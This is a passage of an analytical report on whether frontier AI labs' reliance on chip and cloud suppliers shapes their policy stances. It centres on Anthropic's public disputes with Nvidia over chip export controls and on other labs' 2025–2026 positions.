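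| Effect of a one-year break | Lab's loss | Supplier's loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sales lost, less rent saved | $6bn | |
| Higher price of replacement capacity | $2bn | |
| Rent on capacity that stays empty | | $2bn |
| Fall in the value of the supplier's shares | | $3bn |
| **Total** | **$8bn** | **$5bn** |

A lab depends more on its supplier than the supplier does on it, because the lab would lose more if the supplier cut it off. But the supplier still might not carry out a threat to do so over a bill in Congress. Suppose the bill would cost the supplier $2 billion, and the lab's support makes it 5 percentage points more likely to pass. Silencing the lab is then worth 5% of $2 billion, or $100 million, to the supplier. If cutting off the lab would cost the supplier $5 billion, carrying out the threat would be foolish, and a lab that knows this can ignore the threat.

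More generally, a supplier's threat to punish a lab for supporting a rule is believable when p × V is greater than C, where p is how much the lab's support raises the chance that the rule passes, V is what the rule would cost the supplier, and C is what the supplier would lose by acting on the threat. A supplier might accept a loss larger than p × V to frighten its other customers, although acting on the threat might also drive them to its competitors.

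The answer depends heavily on the supplier. A chip maker with a long waiting list and a small stake in the lab could sell the lab's chips to another customer almost at once. If that lost it only $200 million, and the rule would cost it $50 billion in foreign sales over several years, silencing the lab would be worth $2.5 billion, and its threat to cut off the lab would be credible. Mutual dependence therefore protects Anthropic from Amazon better than it would protect a lab that bought directly from Nvidia. It may also protect OpenAI less well from Microsoft, because Microsoft could keep selling products built on OpenAI's models if it kept its rights to them after a dispute.

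It offers little protection against small punishments either. The cloud company could give the next batch of new chips to a rival lab for three months. The rival would pay the same price, so C would be close to zero, while the first lab might lose hundreds of millions of dollars in sales.

Anthropic would also lose customers in a break. Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms handled 11% of its sales in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025, according to 龙玥's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, a Chinese article based on Reuters' reading of the confidential draft prospectus. At the end of 2025, the two companies were collecting 60% of the $909 million that customers owed Anthropic. They earned about $351 million in fees for this that year, a trivial sum for either of them. But Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, Rijo reported, so it could pay a very high premium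 for replacement capacity if any were for sale.

### Other explanations for what labs say

If suppliers have little leverage, the simplest explanation for the labs' positions is that their leaders believe what they say. The most detailed argument for this comes from Sleepy (2026), a writer who dislikes Anthropic. *英伟达听证会背后，Anthropic派系的五年围猎* describes a five-year hunt of Nvidia by an "Anthropic faction" and traces American limits on chip exports to people around the company.

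On this account, the faction was interested in chips before Anthropic signed any of its big cloud contracts. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who led Anthropic's first large funding round in May 2021, had suggested two years earlier that governments might need to regulate highly concentrated computing power. Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive who also invested in that round, chaired a government commission that recommended stricter limits on exports of chipmaking equipment. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology worked on the same subject, and several of them went to work at the White House in 2021. They included Tarun Chhabra, who now runs Anthropic's national security policy, and Jason Matheny, who became one of the first trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust.

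Sleepy infers a coordinated campaign largely from donations and careers, which cannot establish one, because people who agree about AI risk naturally fund and hire each other. The dates do make it unlikely that Anthropic began supporting chip controls just to suit its later suppliers. But a lab may want to speak about a rule because of its beliefs and still limit what it says for fear of a supplier.

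Customers may influence a lab as much as suppliers do. 龙玥 reported that two unnamed customers each provided 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and that most large customers can leave without breaking a long-term contract. A lab with fixed computing bills has good reason to avoid positions that would alarm customers who can leave. For a lab that sells to banks and hospitals, a reputation for caution may even bring in business.

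Labs also watch their rivals, because a lab that slows down alone loses ground. A law that slows everyone may do it little harm. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, is cynical about Anthropic's requests for such laws and thinks the company uses safety to protect its lead and sell its products. Trent also notes that within hours of Amodei's September 2026 essay calling for slower progress, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had all agreed with it. Their companies get compute in very different ways, so their agreement suggests that suppliers did not determine their positions, though agreeing with an essay is much easier than supporting a bill.

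Government pressure can also make labs cautious. An expert quoted in Fortune (2026) said that a dispute between Anthropic and the federal government could have a "chilling effect" on other companies. OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model, for fear of losing billions of dollars to a similar order. If a lab became more cautious in public after such a dispute, outsiders could easily attribute the change to its suppliers by mistake.

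Labs may also ask only for what they think they can get. In 2026, Amodei recalled that few policymakers had been willing to consider more than a hands-off approach to AI, so Anthropic and other safety advocates had concentrated on transparency laws, export controls and data about AI's effects on jobs. By November he was asking for much more. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the labs, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and a slower pace for the whole frontier.

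Anthropic's obligations to suppliers also grew over the same period. According to 龙玥, its non-cancellable commitments for hosting and computing were $54.6 billion at the end of 2025. By November 2026, its commitments were about $687 billion, excluding those that were conditional or could still be terminated. The two figures may use slightly different definitions, but the increase is far too large for that to explain. If greater dependence on suppliers makes a lab more timid, the effect was too weak to stop Anthropic from asking for stricter laws that year. Dependence could still have led it to soften particular requests, and by then it had also spread its orders over more suppliers, which may have reduced each one's leverage.

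### The selective view

Suppliers might constrain labs only on some questions. On this view, a lab can support a rule that hurts one supplier's foreign sales, but not one that would slow the growth of its own compute. No one appears to have defended this view in print, so it is best treated as a hypothesis. It explains some things that the other two views explain poorly.

On export limits, Anthropic shares an interest with other American chip buyers, including some of its own suppliers. If Nvidia sells fewer chips to China, it may have more to sell to American companies, and Chinese labs will find it harder to catch up. Anthropic opposed Nvidia, one of its suppliers, by backing the GAIN AI Act, a bill that would have made chip makers serve American customers before those in countries under arms embargoes. The Decoder's *Tech giants push for priority chip access through new export restrictions*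 reports that two of Anthropic's other suppliers, Amazon and Microsoft, joined it in backing the bill.

Suppliers are not always so conveniently divided over chips. *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips* (Curi, 2026) reports that Anthropic left the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, in September 2026 because the association was trying to block three chip bills. Its members include both Google and Nvidia, and its spokesperson described its opposition as a consensus. One of the bills would require companies to track their chips, which would help prevent smuggling but would not directly reserve any chips for American buyers. Wanting more chips therefore does not fully explain why a lab would support all three bills, although the lab still benefits if its Chinese competitors have fewer.

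By contrast, a limit on the total compute a lab may use would reduce demand for every supplier's products at once, so the lab would have no supplier on its side. The lab might also have to keep paying for capacity it could no longer use, and Anthropic might lose the part of Amazon's investment that depends on capacity milestones.

Amodei's two essays on slowing AI fit this pattern fairly well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training" and that a coordinated plan need not sacrifice commercial advantage. In the second essay, he called a pause infeasible and undesirable. Hsiao (2026) reported in *AI labs ask to be slowed, Congress stirs* that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had suggested that labs' warnings about AI and hacking were also a sales pitch. So Anthropic was willing to ask for slower progress while the chief executive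 of one of its chip suppliers scoffed at such fears, but it did not ask for fewer chips.

Labs could slow AI progress without buying fewer chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that labs disclose how they use their compute and then move much of it away from capabilities research. In its example, a lab cuts that research from 64% of its compute to 19%, raises the share for serving customers from 19% to 51%, and gives more to safeguards and other research. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration of AI by about a year, which they think is probably not enough. A supplier could sell just as many chips under such a rule, at least while customers wanted the extra service.

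The selective view is hard to distinguish from plain self-interest. A lab that owned every chip it used would still want more chips for itself and fewer for its competitors, and would still dislike a limit on its growth. A lab's refusal to support such a limit is therefore almost no evidence of supplier influence. The two explanations can be told apart only if supply contracts add to the resistance that already comes from the lab's own wish to grow. If they do, a lab should resist limits more after it signs large take-or-pay contracts, and less as those contracts run out. Even that pattern would be hard to detect, because labs usually sign such contracts when they expect to grow quickly.

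Anthropic's recent delay does not settle the matter either. In October 2026, Mowshowitz read Anthropic's prospectus as a sign that it would not slow down alone. A month later Anthropic said it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and would put off the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. Parekh noted that the waiting period was much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wanted the law to require, and that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% that morning. Anthropic may lose some of its lead, which is evidence against the simple claim that it acts only in its own interest. But its suppliers still get paid for the capacity under take-or-pay contracts, so the delay does not show whether Anthropic would do something that cost them money.

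### Why motives are hard to infer

A lab's silence about a bill can have many causes. The Decoder noted that Google and Meta had not commented on the bill that Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic supported. Google buys Nvidia's chips, designs chips that compete with them and rents out both, so its managers may have disagreed about what to say. Meta may have feared Nvidia, or may have seen no need to publicly back a bill that other companies were already promoting.

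What a lab says is also hard to interpret when its interests overlap with its suppliers'. As more of Anthropic's sales go through Amazon and Google, rules that raise costs for those clouds are more likely to hurt Anthropic too. If Anthropic becomes less supportive of such rules, the reason could be self-censorship or concern for its own sales, and both should grow stronger as the relationship deepens. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes the related point that Anthropic sometimes does what Mowshowitz thinks is right on safety despite the disadvantage to itself and sometimes does not, but at other times is constrained by circumstances that outsiders cannot easily see.

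A lab's policy views may also affect which suppliers it chooses. Neural Foundry argues that Anthropic's leaders wanted limits on Nvidia's exports, which gave them a reason to rely less on Nvidia, and that relying less on Nvidia made those limits easier to support. If so, finding that labs with fewer Nvidia chips support stricter export limits would not show that hardware determines policy. Wealth could also explain both the chips a lab uses and the policies it supports, since a rich lab can more easily afford several suppliers and a large policy staff. Neural Foundry offers no inside evidence about Anthropic's motives, and price and availability could explain the company's choice of chips just as well.

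A lab that softens its criticism of a supplier soon after signing a contract may have other reasons for doing so, because politics and technology are changing too. There are also only about five frontier labs outside China, and Anthropic has disclosed far more than the others, so one company's peculiarities can be mistaken for a general rule.

### Where a lab's interests and its supplier's diverge

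The best evidence comes from rules that would cost either labs or their suppliers money and leave the other largely unaffected. A know-your-customer duty, for example, would be a nuisance for cloud companies but would cost most labs little. A cap on the share of compute that labs may spend on making models more capable would hurt labs but have little effect on suppliers, because labs could still rent as many chips as before.

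If a lab supported the cap but avoided the duty, it would be behaving as if it feared its suppliers. If it supported the duty but avoided the cap, it would look self-interested. If it supported both, the most likely explanation would be its leaders' beliefs. If it opposed both, that would reveal little, because many companies dislike regulation in general.

A lab's silence about a rule is weaker evidence that it fears its supplier if the rule would hurt the lab too. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a lab that feared its supplier would stay silent about such a rule 90% of the time, and a lab without that fear would stay silent 80% of the time for reasons of its own. Someone who began with even odds that the lab was afraid should raise that estimate only to 53% after the lab stays silent. If the rule would hurt only the supplier, a lab without that fear might stay silent just 30% of the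 time. With the 90% figure unchanged, silence should then raise the estimate to 75%.

Export limits hurt Nvidia and may help American labs. A lab that publicly supports them is clearly not too afraid of Nvidia to speak, but it stands to gain, so its support is only weak evidence that it would defy a supplier on principle. Amodei's position on legal liability is better evidence of whether self-interest determines what a lab supports. He wants AI companies to remain liable for harm caused by carelessness even when they comply with new AI laws, which could cost Anthropic a lot of money but would have little effect on a company that only sold chips.

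Cloud companies are harder to study than chip makers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all train models, so a law on model developers affects them directly as well as through the labs they supply. A lab and its cloud supplier may both oppose such a law because they would face the same costs, even if the lab's dependence had no influence on it.

The table shows what would be expected on each question under each of the three views. A finding that two views both predict cannot help to choose between them.

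| Question | Dependence constrains labs | Dependence matters little | The constraint is selective |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Will a lab oppose its chip supplier? | Rarely, and less often after it buys more from that supplier | Yes, when its beliefs or business favour it; new contracts change nothing | Yes on foreign sales; no on limits to its own compute |
| Do labs' positions follow their hardware? | Yes: labs that rely most on a chip maker say least about rules that hurt it | No: labs with similar hardware disagree, because their beliefs, customers and politics differ | Partly: labs differ on exports, but all resist limits on total compute |
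| Will labs endorse safety laws that their cloud suppliers oppose? | Seldom, especially if they have only one large cloud supplier | Some will, depending on their beliefs and what the law would cost them | Yes for testing and disclosure; no for laws that reduce demand for compute |
| Do suppliers use their leverage? | Seldom in public, because labs comply; a lab that defies a supplier gets worse terms | No: suppliers go on selling and investing even after open defiance | Only when a lab supports a rule that would shrink the market for compute |
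| Do labs keep their safety commitments? | They weaken promises that would upset suppliers or leave contracted capacity idle | They keep or break promises for other reasons, such as competition | They keep promises about security and testing, but weaken those that would slow the growth of compute |

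## Will a lab oppose its chip supplier? Anthropic, Nvidia and exports to China

Anthropic and Nvidia have argued in public about chip exports to China since the spring of 2025. Nvidia pledged to invest in Anthropic that November, so outsiders can compare what Anthropic said about Nvidia's most sensitive issue before and after it accepted Nvidia's money.

The United States has required licences for sales of certain advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Anthropic wants tighter limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that Chinese labs have talented engineers but too few chips, and that a lead over them would give democracies time to develop powerful AI more carefully. Nvidia replies that a ban gives its Chinese competitor Huawei a protected home market, and that America gains more if the rest of the world builds its AI on American chips. Much of the disagreement is about how quickly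 China could make good chips of its own. Nvidia also has a lot of money at stake. In August 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimated the Chinese market at about $50 billion that year.

### Spring and summer 2025

In March 2025, Anthropic responded to a White House request for input on a national AI plan by asking the government to restrict the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to stay just inside the limits on sales to China. The H20 is slow at arithmetic but moves data in and out of memory quickly, which makes it good at generating text. Labs generate enormous amounts of text when they train models to reason by trial and error, so Anthropic thought the chip was more useful to Chinese labs than regulators had assumed.

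Anthropic's second submission, on 30 April, concerned the "diffusion rule" that the Biden administration had issued in its last days. The rule sorted countries into three tiers and limited how many chips the middle tier could buy. Anthropic supported the rule but wanted it to be stricter about purchases made without a licence. Buyers in the middle tier could order up to 1,700 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without one, and Anthropic warned that smugglers could keep their orders below that threshold. It cited smuggling cases in which people had hidden processors in a fake pregnancy bump and packed GPUs with live lobsters.

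Nvidia's spokesperson told CNBC the next day that American firms should innovate instead of telling "tall tales" about baby bumps and lobsters, and that "America cannot manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI." Later that month Huang said there was no evidence that anyone had diverted AI chips.

Each company got part of what it wanted. In April, the government began requiring licences to export the H20 to China, and Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on inventory and purchase commitments it could no longer use. In May, the Trump administration scrapped the diffusion rule. By July, it had promised to let Nvidia sell the H20 to China again.

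The quarrel also became personal. In June, Huang told reporters in Paris that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said, and claimed that Amodei thought AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Anthropic replied that Amodei had never said this and that he wanted transparency rules for every developer, including Anthropic. On a podcast in July, Amodei called Huang's claim "the most outrageous lie that I've ever heard". Nvidia responded by accusing its critics of "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source".

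Anthropic risked little by opposing Nvidia at this stage. It rented some Nvidia GPUs through cloud companies, but it could also use Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs, and Nvidia owned no shares in Anthropic.

### The GAIN AI Act and Nvidia's investment

The next fight was over the GAIN AI Act, which Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced to put American chip buyers first. In October 2025 the Senate included it in its version of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill. Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than half a century, so legislators often attach measures that might not pass alone.

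Nvidia said that it never deprived American customers to serve anyone else and that the bill addressed a problem that did not exist. Microsoft backed the bill publicly, Amazon's cloud staff told Senate aides privately that they supported it, and Anthropic also backed it. All three companies were buying AI chips during a shortage, and the bill would have given them earlier access.

On 18 November, with the bill still before Congress, Nvidia pledged to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic as part of a deal in which Anthropic would rent Nvidia chips from Microsoft. Anthropic's support for the bill evidently did not deter Nvidia from the deal. Nvidia might have hoped the investment would make Anthropic friendlier, though no public evidence shows that it asked for this.

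Nvidia won the fight over the GAIN AI Act, which Congress left out of the final defence bill in December 2025. On 3 December, Huang met President Trump to discuss export controls and then met lawmakers, according to Reuters' *Jensen Huang Held White House, Capitol Meetings on Export Controls* (2025). Banks said a year later that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the act, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). The White House had also opposed it.

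After allowing H20 sales to resume, Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could also sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if it paid the government 25% of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). In January 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule allowing it to consider licences for the H200 and similar chips case by case. The H200 does arithmetic more than six times as fast as the H20, which Anthropic had wanted to restrict ten months earlier.

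### Amodei's attack on H200 sales

Amodei attacked the decision in an interview at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026, calling the sales "crazy" and comparing them to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing had made the casings. He was responding to Nvidia's argument by saying that if a chip is dangerous in a rival's hands, it hardly matters that the chip is American.

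He repeated the comparison that month in an essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he argued that America should not sell China chips, chipmaking tools or data centres. Nvidia had announced its investment two months before.

Nvidia had apparently not yet paid when he spoke. Anthropic announced in February that its latest funding round included part of the money Nvidia and Microsoft had promised. A lab that feared upsetting an investor would have had good reason to keep quiet until the money arrived. Also in February, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that supports export controls on AI chips, among other policies.

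### The letter on open-weight models

The two companies also disagreed about open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to run. In July 2026, technology companies signed a letter supporting such models. Curi reported that Anthropic was the only major company that did not sign it directly. Amodei responded that he did not oppose open-weight models but was worried about Chinese AI.

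Nvidia has a commercial reason to favour open-weight models, since anyone who runs one needs chips. Anthropic keeps its weights private and charges for access, so a free model of similar quality would take some of its customers. Anthropic's refusal to sign was therefore in its own interest, which makes it weaker evidence of the company's willingness to take risks than the Davos interview. The refusal does show that Anthropic did not feel obliged to join a popular cause that its new investor favoured, even when signing would have done it no immediate harm.

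### Three chip bills and a resignation

By the summer of 2026, Congress was considering stricter measures than the GAIN AI Act. Three chip bills had passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee with bipartisan support, and senators had added them to a package of amendments to the new defence bill. According to Curi, this followed technical help from the White House, which had helped Nvidia defeat Banks's bill the year before.

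The table describes the bills as they stood in early December 2026 and is based mainly on Faisal. The last two columns are inferences from what each bill would do.

| Bill | What it would do | Who would lose most | What an American lab might gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Bar sales of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months; give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips; restrict Chinese firms' remote use of such chips in data centres abroad | Nvidia, AMD and data centres abroad with Chinese customers | More chips for American buyers; weaker Chinese competitors |
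| Chip Security Act | Direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or stock checks for advanced AI chips shipped abroad | Nvidia and AMD, through extra costs and lost sales to buyers who resell to China | Weaker Chinese competitors |
| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing in China of chipmaking machines from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron; give allied countries 150 days to align their own rules | ASML and Tokyo Electron | Weaker Chinese competitors, mostly in later years |

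Nvidia might gain from the MATCH Act, because Huawei would find it harder to get competing chips made. ASML expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China, so it has far more to lose than Nvidia. Anthropic also depends on ASML, though only indirectly.

Mills (2026) reports in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* that the two companies lobbied the Trump administration in September to remove or soften the chip provisions. Trade associations made the same case in public. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, had called the tracking rules in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March.

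Nvidia, a member of the association, may have privately thought it could build the technology that the association publicly doubted. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, said that Nvidia's representatives responded "yeah, of course we can do this" when he discussed the details with them. They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), which cites an interview in MIT Technology Review.

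On 3 September, the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), whose members included Nvidia, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, asked the House and Senate armed services committees to drop all three bills, arguing that they would hurt American dominance in world markets. The AI OVERWATCH Act's sponsors had already cut one period in the bill from two years to 18 months, but ITI called even that "an eternity". Curi described the 18 months as time for Congress to review licences, but later reporting describes a ban on Blackwell-class sales lasting at least that long.

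Anthropic supported all three bills and left ITI over the letter. ITI's spokesperson confirmed the reason and said ITI's members were "aligned" in thinking the bills would undermine American technology.

Anthropic could have stayed in the association and published its own letter, as companies often do when they disagree with their association. By leaving, it gave up a way to lobby Congress on other subjects, such as privacy and trade, and let every member know why. It probably lost more by leaving than it would have by giving a critical interview. It also stopped paying a group to lobby against bills that Anthropic supported.

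### Where the bills and Nvidia stood in December 2026

The bills were close to passing at the start of December. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed them for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Scott's approval was the last that the sponsors needed to put the measures into the final defence bill, Faisal reported, and congressional leaders expected to release the text within days.

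Nvidia was in a much weaker position than a year before. The Justice Department was investigating possible export violations involving Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia's chips. Huang had resigned and then returned after disclosing a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. He testified before Scott's committee on the day Scott endorsed the bills.

Press reports leave it unclear whether Huang now accepts tighter controls. Stanciuc (2026), in *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’*, reported that he argued against them in his statement to two House committees on 1 December. But at the Senate hearing two days later, Banks told Huang that Nvidia had lobbied against his bill "and now you're saying you're for it". Huang had rewritten his statement in the meantime. Hanson (2026), in *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony*,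 compared the two versions and found that Huang had removed his warnings about helping Huawei and about repeating America's mistakes with 5G mobile networks.

*Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang's written testimony to the Senate, does not mention any of the three bills. In it, Huang no longer argues against tighter controls, but he does not endorse them either. His first principle is still that the world's AI infrastructure should use American technology, which was always his main argument for exports. His second is that America should get the most advanced chips first and more of them than any other country. He accepts that "the U.S. government sets policy" and says that Nvidia's job is to comply.

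Nvidia had gone slightly further in a press release on 30 November, expressing "confidence in Congress" to decide with the administration which chips companies may export to countries of concern and in what quantities. It supported a law to give the Commerce Department's new rules on remote access, a subject the AI OVERWATCH Act also covers, a firmer legal basis. It also promised to require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out GPUs to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for checking where chips are. Nvidia said it had always supported "first and best access" for customers in America and allied countries, although it had lobbied against a bill that would have guaranteed American customers first access.

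Nvidia had also supported export controls in general terms before. In December 2025, while the company was fighting the GAIN AI Act, Huang met Republican senators privately. Senator Mike Rounds said afterwards that Nvidia recognised that controls were important for national security (Fortune, 2025).

Huang's account of smuggling changed more clearly. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) quotes him telling Scott, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal* reported that he still had "great confidence" that Nvidia's own customers did not send chips to China. Huang thus conceded the general point that Anthropic made in April 2025, when Nvidia mocked its examples. Anthropic deserves little credit for the concession, since a criminal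 investigation and 11 hours of questioning by House members are more obvious reasons for it.

### Did Anthropic soften after Nvidia invested?

Anthropic's demands became broader after November 2025. If Nvidia's investment had made the company more cautious, its demands should have become narrower or its language milder. In 2025, Anthropic asked the Commerce Department to restrict one weakened chip, lower a threshold and enforce the rules better. In 2026, it supported a temporary ban on much better chips, mandatory tracking and limits on chipmaking machines, all written into laws that a president could not cancel alone.

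The language also became harsher, but a policy submission tends to sound calmer than a television interview. Amodei's essays from January 2025 and January 2026 are a fairer comparison. In the first, written after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model, he said that well-enforced export controls would largely determine whether China could match America in AI. In the second, he called blocking sales of chips and chipmaking tools perhaps the most important single step. His view had hardly changed, but he now attacked the chip makers' arguments more directly.

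He also had more to criticize. In early 2025 the government was tightening export rules, and a year later it was allowing sales of far better chips. Anthropic's language could have become harsher for this reason even if Nvidia's investment had made it somewhat more cautious. Without internal drafts, outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic left out stronger criticism. But it did not show the clearest public signs of self-censorship, which are dropping demands, avoiding the subject and leaving the argument to others.

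### Anthropic had other chips

The most obvious objection is that Anthropic could risk annoying Nvidia because it could also use TPUs and Trainium, as resource dependence theory predicts. If so, the dispute shows that having several suppliers makes a lab freer to oppose one of them, but it isn't evidence of what a lab that relied on Nvidia for nearly all its chips would do.

This is partly right, but Anthropic's use of Nvidia chips grew a great deal during the dispute. It agreed to rent them from Microsoft in November 2025 and from SpaceX starting in May 2026, four months before it left ITI. By November 2026, up to almost a quarter of its compute commitments relied on Nvidia GPUs. If using more of a supplier's chips makes a lab quieter, the effect was too small to see here. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic also signed very large deals for TPUs and Trainium, so Nvidia's share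 of its compute may have risen much less than the size of the Nvidia deals suggests.

Anthropic also gets its Nvidia chips through cloud companies, which makes it harder to punish than a lab that buys them directly.

### Nvidia may have had little reason to retaliate

Nvidia's threats would also have been hard to believe unless Nvidia stood to gain more from silencing Anthropic than it would lose by punishing Anthropic. Suppose a ban on exports to China in 2025 would have cost Nvidia the whole $50 billion Chinese market for a year, and Anthropic's support made a ban one percentage point more likely. Silencing Anthropic would then have been worth $500 million to Nvidia, the same amount Nvidia would have lost if a $10 billion stake in Anthropic had fallen 5% in value.

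The figures are rough, and an effective campaign might raise the chance of a ban by more than one point. But Nvidia had less to lose over time. By late 2026 it had stopped selling the H200 in China and told investors to expect no revenue from the country, although it still earned $2.4 billion there in the latest quarter from less advanced chips, Faisal reported. This is one reason Anthropic's attack in January 2026 is better evidence of independence than its resignation from ITI. In January, Nvidia had just won permission to sell the H200 and still hoped to earn a lot from those sales.

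Opposing Nvidia had also become much safer in Washington, though not among technology companies. When Amodei spoke in Davos, the White House supported the sales he was criticising. By September, the chip bills had the backing of both parties and of conservative groups such as Heritage Action. The *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Scott saying at the December hearing that anyone looking for bipartisanship had found it, and Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, strongly agreeing about the danger of arming China's military.

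### Anthropic may gain from export limits

Others may object that Anthropic opposed Nvidia on exports only to protect its own chip supply and its lead over Chinese competitors. High-bandwidth memory is scarce, so each H200 sold to China uses memory that could go into a chip for another buyer. Chinese labs also sell models that compete with Claude, often at lower prices.

The GAIN AI Act puts American buyers first, so self-interest explains Anthropic's support for it better than its support for the Chip Security and MATCH Acts, which do not give them that priority. Having Chinese rivals is not enough by itself to lead a lab to Anthropic's position, because Google and OpenAI have the same rivals and belonged to the trade group ITI when it lobbied against the bills.

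Even if Anthropic acted entirely out of self-interest, it still openly defied a company that supplied its chips and owned some of its shares. If suppliers had strong leverage over labs, fear of Nvidia should have outweighed at least a modest commercial gain, and it did not. The self-interest objection therefore weakens the case that Anthropic acted on principle more than the case that Nvidia had little leverage over it. The objection would matter more if Anthropic stood to gain so much from the bills that almost any threat was worth ignoring, but that seems unlikely for a rule about tracking chips.

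### How far one lab's example goes

Anthropic's conduct disproves the claim that no frontier lab will publicly oppose a chip maker it depends on. It is also evidence against the weaker claim that a lab becomes quieter about a supplier after buying more from it and accepting its money, at least when the lab also has chips from other suppliers. But one lab's conduct cannot show how common such independence is.

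Anthropic is an unusual case because its founders hold voting control and it uses a mix of chips. Its leaders had also made export controls a central cause before Nvidia invested, so suddenly going quiet would have embarrassed them in front of their staff and their allies in Congress. A lab that had taken no public position could avoid the subject without anyone noticing.

The dispute is also evidence about only one kind of disagreement, in which a lab can have other suppliers on its side, as Anthropic did over the GAIN AI Act. A lab would be expected to speak freely here whether dependence matters little or matters only on some questions, so the dispute is not evidence for one view over the other. The two views could be told apart only if Anthropic supported a rule that would also cost Amazon and Google money and leave Anthropic with no large supplier on its side.

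## Do other labs' positions on chip and compute rules follow their hardware?

In March 2025, OpenAI and Google took nearly the opposite positions from what we would expect if relying on Nvidia discouraged labs from supporting rules that would cost it sales. OpenAI, which ran almost entirely on Nvidia GPUs, asked for strict limits on chip sales to China. Google, which designs its own chips, complained that American export rules put too much of a burden on cloud companies. Their positions make it less likely that Anthropic felt free to criticise Nvidia because it ran many of its models on Google's and Amazon's chips.

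It is fairer to compare labs on occasions when all of them could have spoken. Comparing one lab's boldest speech with another's most cautious filing can make them look more different than they are. There have been four such occasions since the start of 2025: the White House's request for ideas for an AI Action Plan, the diffusion rule that limited chip sales to many countries, the GAIN AI Act, and the three chip bills of 2026. Besides export limits, the labs could have commented on tracking chips' locations, reporting large training runs, and know-your-customer duties for cloud companies.

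### What the companies asked for in spring 2025

The White House took comments on the Action Plan from 6 February to 15 March 2025. NITRD, the office that coordinates federal research on computing, published 10,068 of them. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic each sent one. Microsoft had not published its response by mid-March (Fortune, 2025), but its president, Brad Smith, had given the company's views on the diffusion rule in a blog post on 27 February. It is unclear whether xAI responded.

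In OpenAI's response, its vice president of global affairs, Lehane (2025), proposed keeping the diffusion rule's three tiers of countries but moving most of the middle tier into the top one. Only countries that had let controlled chips leak to China and its allies would stay in the middle. He also proposed ending the limits on how many chips each country could buy. For China, he proposed keeping the existing controls and wrote that the government "could" add chips needed for "large-scale inference and RL training", which means running trained models and training models by trial and error. A week earlier, Anthropic had asked the government to restrict Nvidia's H20 chip because it was good at this kind of work. Lehane did not name the H20, but his suggestion also threatened its sales to China.

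Other parts of OpenAI's response would have helped Nvidia. Ending the country limits would have let Nvidia sell more chips to countries in the middle tier, and Lehane called for countries to ban chips from Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor.

In Microsoft's *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep in the AI global race*, Smith made a similar case against the country limits, arguing that they would push customers in countries such as Poland, India and the United Arab Emirates towards Chinese suppliers. Microsoft had a lot to lose because it planned to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure that year, much of it abroad. In January it had said it was "confident" it could "comply fully" with the rule, according to EMEA Tribune's *Google calls for weakened copyright and export rules in AI policy proposal* (2025). Its tone changed after a new president took office, and no change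 of supplier explains the shift.

OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on the part of the rule that mattered most to a cloud company. Both wanted to drop the country limits, take friendly countries out of the middle tier and keep the security requirements for data centres. OpenAI still got most of its compute from Microsoft, so it may have avoided contradicting its supplier. But it also had its own reasons to want chips abroad. In May 2025 it announced a large data centre in the United Arab Emirates, planned with other partners. OpenAI also asked for tighter limits than Microsoft did on chips for China, where Nvidia had most to lose.

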